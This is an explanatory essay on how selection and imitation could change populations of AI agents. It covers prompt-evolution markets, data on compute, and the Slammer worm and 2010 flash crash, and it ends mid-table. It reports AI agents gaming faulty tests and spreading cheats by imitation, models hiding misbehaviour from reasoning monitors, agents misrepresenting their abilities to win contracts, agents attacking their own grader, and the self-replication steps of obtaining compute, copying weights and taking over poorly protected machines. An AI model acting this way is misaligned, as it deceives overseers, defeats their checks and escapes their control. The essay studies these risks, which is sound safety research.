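In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers in each of 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. The researchers made the first 20 prompts by having the same model rewrite one plain instruction in different ways.

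Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, agents were fined 500 units for each wrong answer. In the token market, errors cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token they wrote (a token is a word or part of a word). An agent whose balance fell below zero left the population. The software then chose one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round, had the model rewrite its prompt, and started a new agent with the new prompt and 1,000 units.

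The agents had no access to the payment rules, no feedback and no memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't have reached higher profits by planning. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the market either.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times, and also ran a neutral condition with no payments or bankruptcies ten times. The table gives averages over the ten runs.

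| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founders with living descendants at the end | Share of the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 of 20 | 47% |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 of 20 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 of 20 | 32% |

In eight of the ten token-market runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder. That never happened in the neutral runs.

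In the neutral condition, the software removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen agents. This shows the effects of rewriting and chance without selection. A model that rewrites a prompt many times might tend to make it more thorough, which would raise accuracy in any market. The rise to 67 percent in the neutral condition is consistent with this, but with only ten runs it could be due to chance.

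Rewriting therefore can't explain the results in the token market, where accuracy and length both fell, but it may explain some of the improvement in the accuracy market. Chance would not easily produce the final gap between 94 and 67 percent, but it could easily produce the gap between 443 and 383 tokens. The neutral populations also replaced agents almost three times as often as the accuracy market did, so rewriting could have changed them more.

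### Why accuracy collapsed

Language models do long arithmetic better when they write out the steps. In the token market, the surviving prompts contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator", which saved tokens by suppressing those steps. The agents then got most answers wrong, but a wrong answer earned as much as a right one.

Biologists use the term "correlated traits" for characteristics that change together under selection. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between accuracy and tokens written was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was 0.78 in the neutral condition, so selection didn't create the link. In the Price equation, if z is an agent's accuracy and f is its number of successors, the covariance between them is negative even when f depends only on how little the agent writes, because the agents that write least leave the most successors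 and also make the most mistakes.

Farm animals show the same effect. According to *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm*, studies have linked selection for growth to poorer walking and leg disorders, and breeders who want to improve both growth and walking have to take both into account. A market could likewise take both accuracy and token use into account by fining errors and charging for tokens. With both rules applied together at the experiment's prices, an agent with the accuracy market's final averages would lose 373 units a round, and one with the token market's final averages would lose 510. The more accurate agent would have an advantage, but both would go bankrupt unless customers paid more per answer.

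In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found that training two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social-media users also changed other traits. Harmful content, such as false product claims and disinformation, increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, despite instructions to be truthful. For example, disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of one model's social-media posts. The other model's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent, so greater popularity does not always come with more deception. It would be hard to predict from the incentive alone which other traits will change.

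### Why two and a half generations were enough

The token market replaced 1.99 agents a round, or about 50 over 25 rounds, which is roughly two and a half turnovers of a population of 20. The accuracy market replaced 0.74 agents a round, which is less than one turnover over the same 25 rounds. Theoretical takeover times are often hundreds of generations.

Selection was fast mainly because the differences in profit were large. In the token market, an agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer, the average at the start, lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. An agent that wrote fewer than 100 tokens could keep operating indefinitely. The largest lineage typically grew from one of 20 agents to 93 percent of the population. The ratio of its members to all other agents therefore rose about ninefold per turnover, a growth advantage of about 800 percent in the takeover formula.

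Luck inflates this estimate because the estimate tracks whichever lineage won. In the neutral condition, where no lineage had an advantage, the largest still grew about 2.4-fold per turnover.

The founders' prompts also varied from the start, so selection could act before any new useful change appeared. *Embracing Complexity*, which discusses evolution experiments with yeast, similarly concludes that existing variants respond to selection before new mutations do. In the accuracy market, replacing the worst agents with altered copies of the best could raise the average in one turnover.

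The small population also helped, since even a unique prompt made up a twentieth of it. But the strength of the advantage mattered more. With ninefold growth per turnover, a type that began as one in a million would make up half the population after just over six turnovers, whereas a type that began as one in 20 with a 10 percent advantage would need 31.

Agents inherited only a short piece of text, so producing a new generation didn't require training a new model. A generation could therefore be far shorter than the three months to a year that Lo and Zhao assume for a cycle of training and deployment. A new prompt can change how an agent uses its model's abilities, but doesn't give the model new ones.

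Larger financial reserves would slow this kind of selection. An agent in the accuracy market could lose at most 400 units a round, so if each had started with 10,000 units, none could have gone bankrupt within 25 rounds. Patient owners with money can likewise keep a losing agent running. The researchers also let only the five most profitable agents leave successors, whereas a real business might copy a mediocre agent because it is familiar or nobody has compared it with the others.

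Selection can slow down once it has improved the population. An agent in the accuracy market breaks even when 80 percent of its answers are right, so bankruptcies become rare once most agents do better than that.

New variation can also stop one type of agent from taking over completely. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulation in which 512 users copy the AI assistants that perform best and occasionally switch to a random alternative. Under moderate selection, no type takes over, and the mix of assistants keeps fluctuating around a typical composition.

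Pilgrim and colleagues designed their market to be simple rather than realistic. They used one model and one kind of task, and adjusted some settings after a pilot. The results show that selection can change agents' behaviour within a few generations, but not how often real markets create such large advantages. Many real customers would also stop paying for wrong answers, but only if they could check the answers.

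### Cheating that spread by example

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied a change in behaviour that required no new agents. The 17 experiments involved about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. Their instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy a test and required them to report any task they couldn't complete. Some cheated anyway, for example by making the program return the wrong answer the test required.

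Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model called gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents and gave each team a file showing each member's code from the previous round and whether the automatic tests had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

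Agents also cheated when they had no example to copy. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33 percent of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system would accept code if it passed the visible tests. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled the file's contents. Adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for gpt-5.6-luna, and from 9 to 86 percent for the older gpt-4.1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat in 84 attempts and reported the faulty test each time.

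Rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer checked the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file still cheated.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On the first of two problems, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent.

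The planted cheater can't have caused most of the initial 11 percent, because that was about 21 of the 191 unplanted agents in a network and the cheater had only six neighbours. Honest failures may have prompted some of the other cheating. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none did when the file was empty. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even those next to the planted cheater. The gap between 44 and 2 percent may therefore be partly due to which problem the agents were working on.

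### Spread without reproduction

Between the first and last of those rounds, the ratio of cheating to honest agents grew by about half per round, although nobody replaced any agents. In the takeover formula, this is a growth advantage of about 50 percent per time step, where a time step is the interval between one look at a neighbour's work and the next. Generation time therefore doesn't limit how fast a trait can spread by imitation, and agents that run for years could change their behaviour in an afternoon.

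Human culture also changes within generations. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) compared changes in the dimensions of human artefacts, such as arrowheads and pots, with changes in animals' bodies. In a thousand years, a typical artefact dimension changed by 42 percent and a typical animal dimension by 6 percent. Artefacts still changed faster when Perreault measured change per generation. One likely reason is that people can learn from anyone alive, while genes pass only from parents to offspring.

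A copied behaviour can also die out. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, consider a chain in which each agent reads k programs that passed the tests and then writes its own. While cheats are rare, their share of the passing programs is multiplied at each step by

R = kθ/u

Here θ is the chance that an agent cheats when exactly one of the k examples is a cheat, and u is the chance that it passes the tests when none of the examples is a cheat. Cheating spreads if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1.

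Suppose agents read five examples and θ is 10 percent. If they pass 80 percent of the time without seeing a cheat, R is about 0.6 and cheating fades. If harder problems lower that pass rate to 30 percent, R is about 1.7, and cheats grow from one in a million passing programs to one in a hundred in 18 steps. Hard problems favour cheating because fewer honest solutions dilute it.

In some of the chains Hu and colleagues ran on hard problems, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more often after the agent that introduced the cheat had left. The code comments justifying the cheat also became more persuasive as the chains went on.

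Models differ greatly in how readily they copy. After seeing five examples of one kind of cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 74 percent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost never did. In Vaid's study, the OpenAI models copied and Claude Opus 5.5 didn't, so neither company's models are consistently more resistant.

Warnings can reduce copying if they arrive early enough. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated when the file showed a cheat without a label, compared with 82 percent when it showed that the tests had accepted the cheat. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96 to 68 percent. A human reviewer would therefore have to warn the team before an automatic test accepted the code, or design the test to accept code only after someone had checked it.

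Ideas can spread the same way cheats do. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) created beliefs that agents passed on through messages and files, but a brief warning in an agent's instructions protected it almost completely.

Replacing agents with fresh ones may remove much of the behavior that agents have picked up by imitation. In Vaid's study, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of the others. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 percent. The habit would probably last longer if operators saved the cheat in a shared library or used it to train the next model.

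Similar spread may have happened outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a group of OpenAI agents in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread through a message board. However, many of the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

Imitation doesn't change the number of agents, so it can't by itself create the crowding that would push their earnings down to running costs. But if agents negotiated their own pay, imitation could quickly spread a willingness to accept less.

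### Agents that could copy and support themselves

Agents did not control their own reproduction in either the market experiment or Vaid's. Pilgrim and colleagues' software decided which agents to remove and which to copy, and Vaid's agents didn't reproduce at all. The agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) have more control, because they can spend energy to create a new agent that inherits their personality traits with some mutation. But they live in a simulated world that researchers built, where food and lifespan follow fixed rules.

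The token market didn't reach a Malthusian equilibrium either. In the last round, the average agent still spent 160 units to earn 100. The population stayed at 20 only because each replacement arrived with 1,000 new units. Over a whole run, these starting balances supplied about as much money as the agents earned from their answers. Without that subsidy, the population would have shrunk until the remaining agents could cover their costs.

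A small trial in the real economy also depended on a subsidy. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) gave each of six agents a $600 budget and left them to find ways to earn money online. None earned enough to keep itself running, partly because many websites require a phone number or other evidence that the user is human. The researchers eventually introduced an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85, a stranger bought one agent's book of essays for $5, the first money any agent had earned on its own.

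## AI systems in 2026: who copies them, how fast, and whether they evolve on their own

Unlike the six agents in OpenLife, most AI agents don't have to support themselves. A company or a customer pays for the machines, decides how many copies to run, and shuts the copies down when the work is finished or the money runs out.

### How people start and stop copies

A model is a large file of numbers called weights. To run it, an operator loads the weights into the memory of a group of chips, which can then work on many separate tasks at once. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) defines an agent as one continuously running session of a model. By that definition, if the chips have room, the operator can add a copy in seconds by opening another session that uses the weights already loaded. If the chips are full, the operator has to load the weights onto more chips,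 which takes longer. Reading a one-terabyte file at ten gigabytes a second, for example, takes 100 seconds.

Live Science reported in September 2026 that roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to find a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is up to 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years for a person working 2,000 hours a year. OpenAI chose how many agents to run and could use the chips for something else afterwards.

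Developers don't control every copy of their models, because some companies, including the Chinese firm Z.ai, publish the weights. Anyone can then run as many copies as their chips allow, and the developer can't recall them. *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses by the research group Epoch AI, ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best of these open-weight models at hacking in October 2026. The best closed models, whose weights are kept secret, had reached the same level six to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, anyone will be able to copy a model with similar hacking skills about half a year after the best closed models reach a new level.

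### How fast the hardware limit rises

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The chips would draw over 10 gigawatts of electricity, not counting the rest of the servers and data centres.

New computing capacity is arriving quickly by the standards of heavy industry. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. There are signs of a further slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

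Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold while computing power rose 2.6-fold. Newer chips have improved at running agents by more than their raw speed suggests. At 4.6-fold a year, capacity doubles about every five and a half months, though Epoch expects growth to slow.

For example, suppose one model's copies occupy 1 percent of the world's AI chips and its operator can somehow take over the rest. If the copies double every hour, they fill every chip in less than seven hours. Over the following year they can increase only another 4.6-fold, even if hardware keeps growing at the recent rate. As with uploads, faster copying would barely change that total.

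An organisation can grow faster than the world's hardware for a while by taking a larger share of it. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI. At the recent rate of hardware growth, an organisation that began with 1 percent of world capacity and doubled its use every month would need all the world's capacity after about eight months. Epoch estimates that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so the leading developers have some room to expand their share. After that, they could keep growing that fast only if the whole industry built hardware faster. The industry already invests close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch thinks such an acceleration would require dramatic economic changes.

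One shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Li and Bye treat its supply as the main limit on how many chips manufacturers can produce, and note that slow data-centre construction could delay the use of those chips.

This hardware is also easier to locate than software. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. In principle, those two governments could therefore limit most copying of the largest models. The count may miss some chips, however. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia.

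### How cheaper models raise the limit

The number of agents that a given stock of chips can run depends on the model. Using projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027, Li and Bye estimate that the resulting hardware could run today's best models for as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees work. That equals about 33 million to 167 million agents running nonstop, since each would work 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour week. The same hardware could support about 1.9 billion agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model.

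Switching to the cheaper model would therefore multiply the number of agents by 11 to 57 without adding chips. At the recent rate, hardware growth would take 19 to 32 months to do the same. Operators could switch in days but would have to accept less capable agents. They may not face that choice for long, because prices for a given level of AI performance are falling faster than those of any earlier transformative technology, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

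Such a switch combines growth with selection, since the total number of agents can rise while the expensive model disappears.

More agents may also mean less income for each. Leading developers' revenue has been growing about fivefold a year, and Li and Bye calculate that it would reach an annual rate of roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if that growth continued. They also calculate that the new hardware would bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion if a fifth of it served paying customers at current prices. If customers spent only $1 trillion on that fifth, prices would have to fall by 62 to 81 percent for all of it to be used.

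A fall that large could remove most or all of the profit operators make on each copy. Prices could drop below the full cost of an agent for a time, because an owner who has already paid for a chip gains by running it whenever the price covers electricity and upkeep. Investors would then stop ordering chips, and the hardware limit would rise more slowly.

For now, the capacity to run models is in short supply. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity more than triples each year but that demand appears to be growing much faster, which would let operators keep charging more than their costs. Li and Bye stress that demand is the main uncertainty in their forecast. Whether or not demand keeps outgrowing capacity, prices will depend on how quickly companies build data centres and find work for agents, so they would take months or years to fall to running costs.

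### Tests of self-replication

All this assumes that people keep deciding which models to run. An agent that could obtain machines and start its own copies would not need their permission, and researchers have tested for that ability since at least 2023.

The early results disagreed, partly because the tests measured different things. In March 2024 Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus fell below the company's warning threshold for autonomous replication. In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two systems using much smaller models had copied themselves. The one using Meta's Llama 3.1 made a separate working copy in half of its trials, and the one using Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 did so in 90 percent. But both models had freely available weights, and the systems already had access to a suitable machine, so they didn't have to obtain a protected file or find someone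 to pay for the hardware.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, separated these steps in *RepliBench*, published in April 2025. Its 20 groups of tasks covered obtaining money and computing power, copying protected weights, installing a copy and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models tested. In 15 of the 20 groups, it was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, that fell to nine groups. Models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that lasted. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. Later that year it reported that average success on such tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025.

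An agent that can complete each task separately may still fail to complete them all in sequence. If it had a 60 percent chance at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four about 13 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, it would do so about 66 percent of the time. A moderate improvement at each step can therefore greatly increase the chance of completing the whole sequence, and the models of 2026 are much stronger than those in the 2025 tests.

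Some of the skills involved have advanced. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, without human help, produced working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of the agents' activity targeted the system that graded them, and breaking into a company's computers does not show that agents could keep copies running there for months.

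Keeping copies running may remain the harder part. The best models need groups of expensive chips, whose owners have good reason to notice if someone else is using them. An agent that earned enough to cover its own costs would avoid that problem, but none of the OpenLife agents did. Smaller models could run on many more machines, so an escaped population would have more places to run as small models become more capable.

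### Natural selection or breeding

Long before anyone could test the idea, people doubted that machines would always need human help. In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat us kindly because their existence would depend on ours. Lo and Zhao quote Butler and cite a 1991 essay by Farmer and Belin, who thought early artificial life-forms would depend on humans to reproduce but might later modify themselves and become autonomous. Farmer and Belin argued that people should act early to shape how these life-forms evolved.

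Researchers disagree about whether evolution can begin while people still do the copying. The debate usually starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: variants must exist, they must pass on their differences, and some must leave more copies than others. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems would come to meet all three. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in 2026 that AI could begin to evolve in uncontrolled ways.

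Commercial AI already seems to meet the conditions for selection. Models vary because developers train them differently. They pass on traits when a developer reuses their weights or trains a new model on an older one's output, a method called distillation. Some models are also copied more than others because they compete for resources, which Lo and Zhao list as computing power, capital and attention. Models can meet these conditions without having a goal of reproducing.

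The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AI development may fit a minimal definition of natural selection, but argue that it more closely resembles the domestication of animals. Breeders choose which animals reproduce, and often choose docile ones. AI developers and customers can also look ahead and choose obedient, harmless systems, so even a ruthless market wouldn't necessarily produce selfish ones. Boudry defended this view again in 2026. Both philosophers agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be very dangerous if they went feral and reproduced without supervision.

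Both sides can accept Lewontin's conditions, since breeding only the tamest cattle also meets them. They disagree about what determines how many copies each type leaves. Boudry and Friederich expect people to set this number, f in the Price equation, according to what they want, while Hendrycks expects competition to dictate people's choices.

The breeding view describes AI practice in 2026 well. Developers decide which models to release, and customers decide which to use. Even the 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem existed because OpenAI wanted a proof. But animal breeders have often produced traits they didn't want, and AI developers have additional problems.

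A developer can select only for what it can observe. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study in which Baker and colleagues penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. Pilgrim and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Ying and colleagues in which agents rewrote their own instructions while bidding for contracts. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. A customer who hires the agent with the most impressive claims is choosing freely, as the breeding view requires, but is helping deceptive agents spread.

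The same selection method can also have different effects on different models. In a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, which Pilgrim and colleagues also describe, agents played a game in which they could give to one another, and the more successful half survived each of ten generations. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those built on GPT-4o. The experiment couldn't separate the effect of selection from each model's tendency to write more or less generous strategies. Either way, a breeder who tested the method only on Claude and expected the same result from GPT-4o would have been wrong. Selection can also have unwanted effects, as in the simulated market where agents became cheaper and worse at arithmetic.

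Harris identifies a risk that remains even if developers breed the best-performing programs. In the model of self-designing AI, a program's performance is related to how much it benefits people but doesn't fully determine it. The benefit settles at the level that top performance would predict if there is a limit to how much harm a program can do, but without a limit the outcome can be catastrophic even though performance reaches its maximum. Suppose 999 of every thousand top performers each do one unit of good and the other does a million units of harm. The average program then does about 999 units of harm, although a developer who tested a handful would probably find them all excellent.

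Unlike a farmer, however, a software developer can keep an exact copy of every earlier model, stop all the running copies of a bad one within minutes if they are on its own machines, and go back to the last good version. This makes mistakes in breeding much less serious if the developer notices them. AI's dependence on human help may also limit the damage. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI that can't repair itself never drives the human population to zero, because the AI also declines when there are fewer people to maintain it.

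Hendrycks's strongest reply is that the breeders, here the AI developers, compete with each other. A developer that rejects a profitable but risky trait may lose customers to one that accepts it, and then has less money for chips. Selection then acts on the developers themselves, much as it acts on countries in Bostrom's argument. I give this reply more weight than the observation that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, because it explains why people might knowingly choose copies they would rather not have.

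### What each view implies for speed

If people breed AI systems, a generation lasts one release or deployment cycle. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, followed by Fable 5.1 and then Fable 5.2 on November 9, so new versions came about 11 weeks apart on average. The table applies the takeover formula to that interval and three others, for a type that starts at a frequency of one in a million.

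| Who or what chooses the copies | Assumed generation | Takeover with a 10% advantage | Takeover with a 100% advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers releasing new models | 11 weeks | 31 years | 4 years |
| Customers reviewing their choice of model | 1 month | 12 years | 20 months |
| Software that tests and rewrites prompts | 1 day | 145 days | 20 days |
| Agents that replace one another unsupervised | 1 hour | 6 days | 20 hours |

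The first two rows leave time for most institutions to respond. However, the formula assumes that the better type grows gradually, whereas a developer can withdraw an old model and move every customer to the new one on the same day, so the new model takes over within a single generation. Breeding can therefore change a population faster than unguided selection would. This is less worrying because a known company made the change and can usually reverse it.

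The third row shows that breeding doesn't have to happen at human speed either. Pilgrim and colleagues describe tools such as PromptBreeder and EvoPrompt, which repeatedly alter an agent's instructions, test the results and keep the best. A person sets the goal, and the software makes every choice after that. A generation can take only as long as the test, possibly minutes. Boudry and Friederich would presumably still call this domestication because a human chose the goal, even though nobody would look at most of the variants. The breeding view alone therefore doesn't seem to imply that change will be slow.

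Selection between developers takes years. Suppose one company's business grows fivefold a year, as the leading developers' revenue has recently, while an equally large but more cautious rival grows fourfold. After about three years, the cautious company will be half as large as the other. If its investors expected this, they might demand a change of policy within months, just as Bostrom's coalition might abandon restraint before losing its lead. Three years is long enough for a legislature to impose the same safety rule on both companies, after which neither would lose customers by being cautious.

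The last row applies only if AI systems go feral, and the hour is an assumption, since nobody has measured turnover in such a population. Hardware would still limit its growth. Agents that paid for computing power would have to outbid ordinary customers for chips already in demand. Agents that stole it could spread without waiting for new chips, rental contracts or model releases, but only to machines that were badly protected and powerful enough to run them. Their numbers could then grow as fast as they found such machines, until none were left or the owners shut the agents down.

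## The Slammer worm and the 2010 flash crash: software faster than human response

On Saturday, 25 January 2003, a worm that became known as Slammer, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, spread across badly protected machines in minutes, faster than their owners could shut it down. On 6 May 2010, automated trading drove US share prices down, also within minutes. By then, one exchange had installed software that could stop trading without a human decision.

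Researchers and regulators timed both events closely, in places to the second, so we can see how late the human responses came and how much an automatic response helped. Neither event involved selection among digital agents.

### Slammer: a fix that many owners had not installed

The number of computers infected by Slammer doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). At that pace, the worm would have gone from one computer to 75,000 in just over 16 doublings, or less than two and a half minutes. Growth slowed because after about three minutes the worm's own traffic had used up the bandwidth (the capacity to carry data) in large parts of the network, and new copies had to compete with existing ones for what was left. Slammer still reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten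 minutes, and at least 75,000 altogether.

Slammer copied itself faster than the earlier worm Code Red but infected fewer machines. Code Red doubled only once every 37 minutes, yet it infected more than 359,000 machines in July 2001. Slammer's speed did increase the risk to uncommon software. A worm that fast could infect all the machines running a program in under an hour, even if there were only 20,000 of them. Moore and colleagues note that people had not thought programs running on so few machines were very vulnerable to worms, because a worm would rarely find one of those machines.

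People reacted quickly by ordinary standards, and many sites were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour. But an hour is more than 420 times as long as Slammer initially took to double, and even the earliest blocking began long after the worm had reached almost every machine it could infect. If it started from one machine and kept doubling at its initial rate, defenders had about 80 seconds to act before it reached 1 percent of its eventual victims. A worm that doubled every 37 minutes would have infected only about three times as many machines after an hour's delay.

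Blocking relieved the congested networks but did not remove the worm from infected machines. Moore and colleagues tracked the blocking for 12 hours but do not report how long owners took to repair their computers.

The worm was easy to notice because it sent traffic continuously. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) argues that if it had stopped sending it after ten minutes, investigators would probably have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. The worm carried no instructions to do damage, but the congestion it caused led airlines to cancel flights, put cash machines out of service and disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle.

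A researcher discovered the underlying weakness in July 2002, and Microsoft released a fix before the weakness became public. Microsoft had therefore noticed the problem and decided how to respond about six months before the attack, but it left installation to the owners of the machines. A computer with the fix was safe however fast the worm copied itself, so the 90 percent is a share of only the computers that still lacked it.

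The owners of vulnerable machines had good reason to install the fix. Most of Slammer's disruption came from infected machines overloading their own sites' networks, so the organisations that delayed suffered much of the resulting harm. Yet many hadn't installed the fix after six months, which suggests that publishing a defence and expecting people to adopt it in their own interest may not be enough.

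Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against fast worms have to be automatic. They also recommended that important networks prevent a few machines from taking all the bandwidth. Such a limit doesn't depend on recognising a particular program. It would have kept more of the network usable, though it wouldn't have protected anyone's computer from infection.

### The flash crash: a five-second pause

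The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate US shares and futures respectively, investigated the crash together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their joint report. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

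| Time on 6 May 2010 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts an automated program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 p.m. | The E-Mini's price falls about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 p.m. | The price falls another 1.7 percent |
| 2:45:28 p.m. | The exchange's software stops E-Mini trading |
| 2:45:33 p.m. | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
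| About 2:51 p.m. | The selling program finishes |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Most individual shares are back at normal prices |

The fund company's program sold contracts at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within moments, first bought many of the contracts and then began reselling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This reselling raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, even though hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts. The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using manual trading and programs that took account of price.

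When the pause began, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, and the program still had about 40,000 to sell. The price had just fallen 1.7 percent in 15 seconds. In another minute at that rate, it would have fallen nearly 7 percent more, and an exchange official would have struggled to establish what was happening in that time. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-Mini market, had already programmed its system to interrupt this kind of cascade without waiting for an official to decide.

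In the five and a half minutes after the pause, the program sold its remaining contracts, more than it had sold in the previous 13 minutes, yet the price rose. This fits the regulators' explanation that the five-second pause eased the pressure to sell and gave buyers time to return, but buyers might have come back anyway once prices looked low enough. The regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but warned, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, that five seconds might be too short if major news were moving the market.

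### Automatic stops that made things worse

Individual shares had no common pause of this kind, but many trading firms had built pauses into their own systems so that staff could check what was happening before trading resumed. At about 2:45 p.m., sudden price falls set off many of these pauses at once. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether some catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market altogether.

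With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a cent, while others sold for as much as $100,000. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell nearly 1,000 points, and CNNMoney (2010) reported that the fall briefly erased $1 trillion in market value. But over 98 percent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. sold within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. People needed about 15 minutes to check their data and return to trading. After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40.

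Each firm's automatic stop was fast and sensible for that firm, but together the stops removed the buyers that everyone else needed. The futures exchange's pause avoided this problem because it stopped buyers and sellers at the same moment. The E-Mini therefore recovered first partly because of speed and partly because one rule applied to everyone in that market.

After the crash of October 1987, the exchanges also adopted a rule in 1988 for halting the whole market, but it wasn't triggered in 2010. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) recounts that the rule required a 10 percent fall and the market fell 9 percent. Even a 10 percent fall wouldn't have stopped trading at that hour, because that trigger didn't apply after 2:30 p.m. The SEC had approved those conditions 12 years earlier, and later changed them to suit high-speed electronic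 trading.

### Five weeks for a temporary rule, nine years for a permanent one

| Step | Time after the crash |
|---|---|
| The regulators' staffs publish preliminary findings | 12 days |
| The SEC approves automatic pauses for shares in the S&P 500 | 5 weeks |
| The staffs publish their full findings | Almost 5 months |
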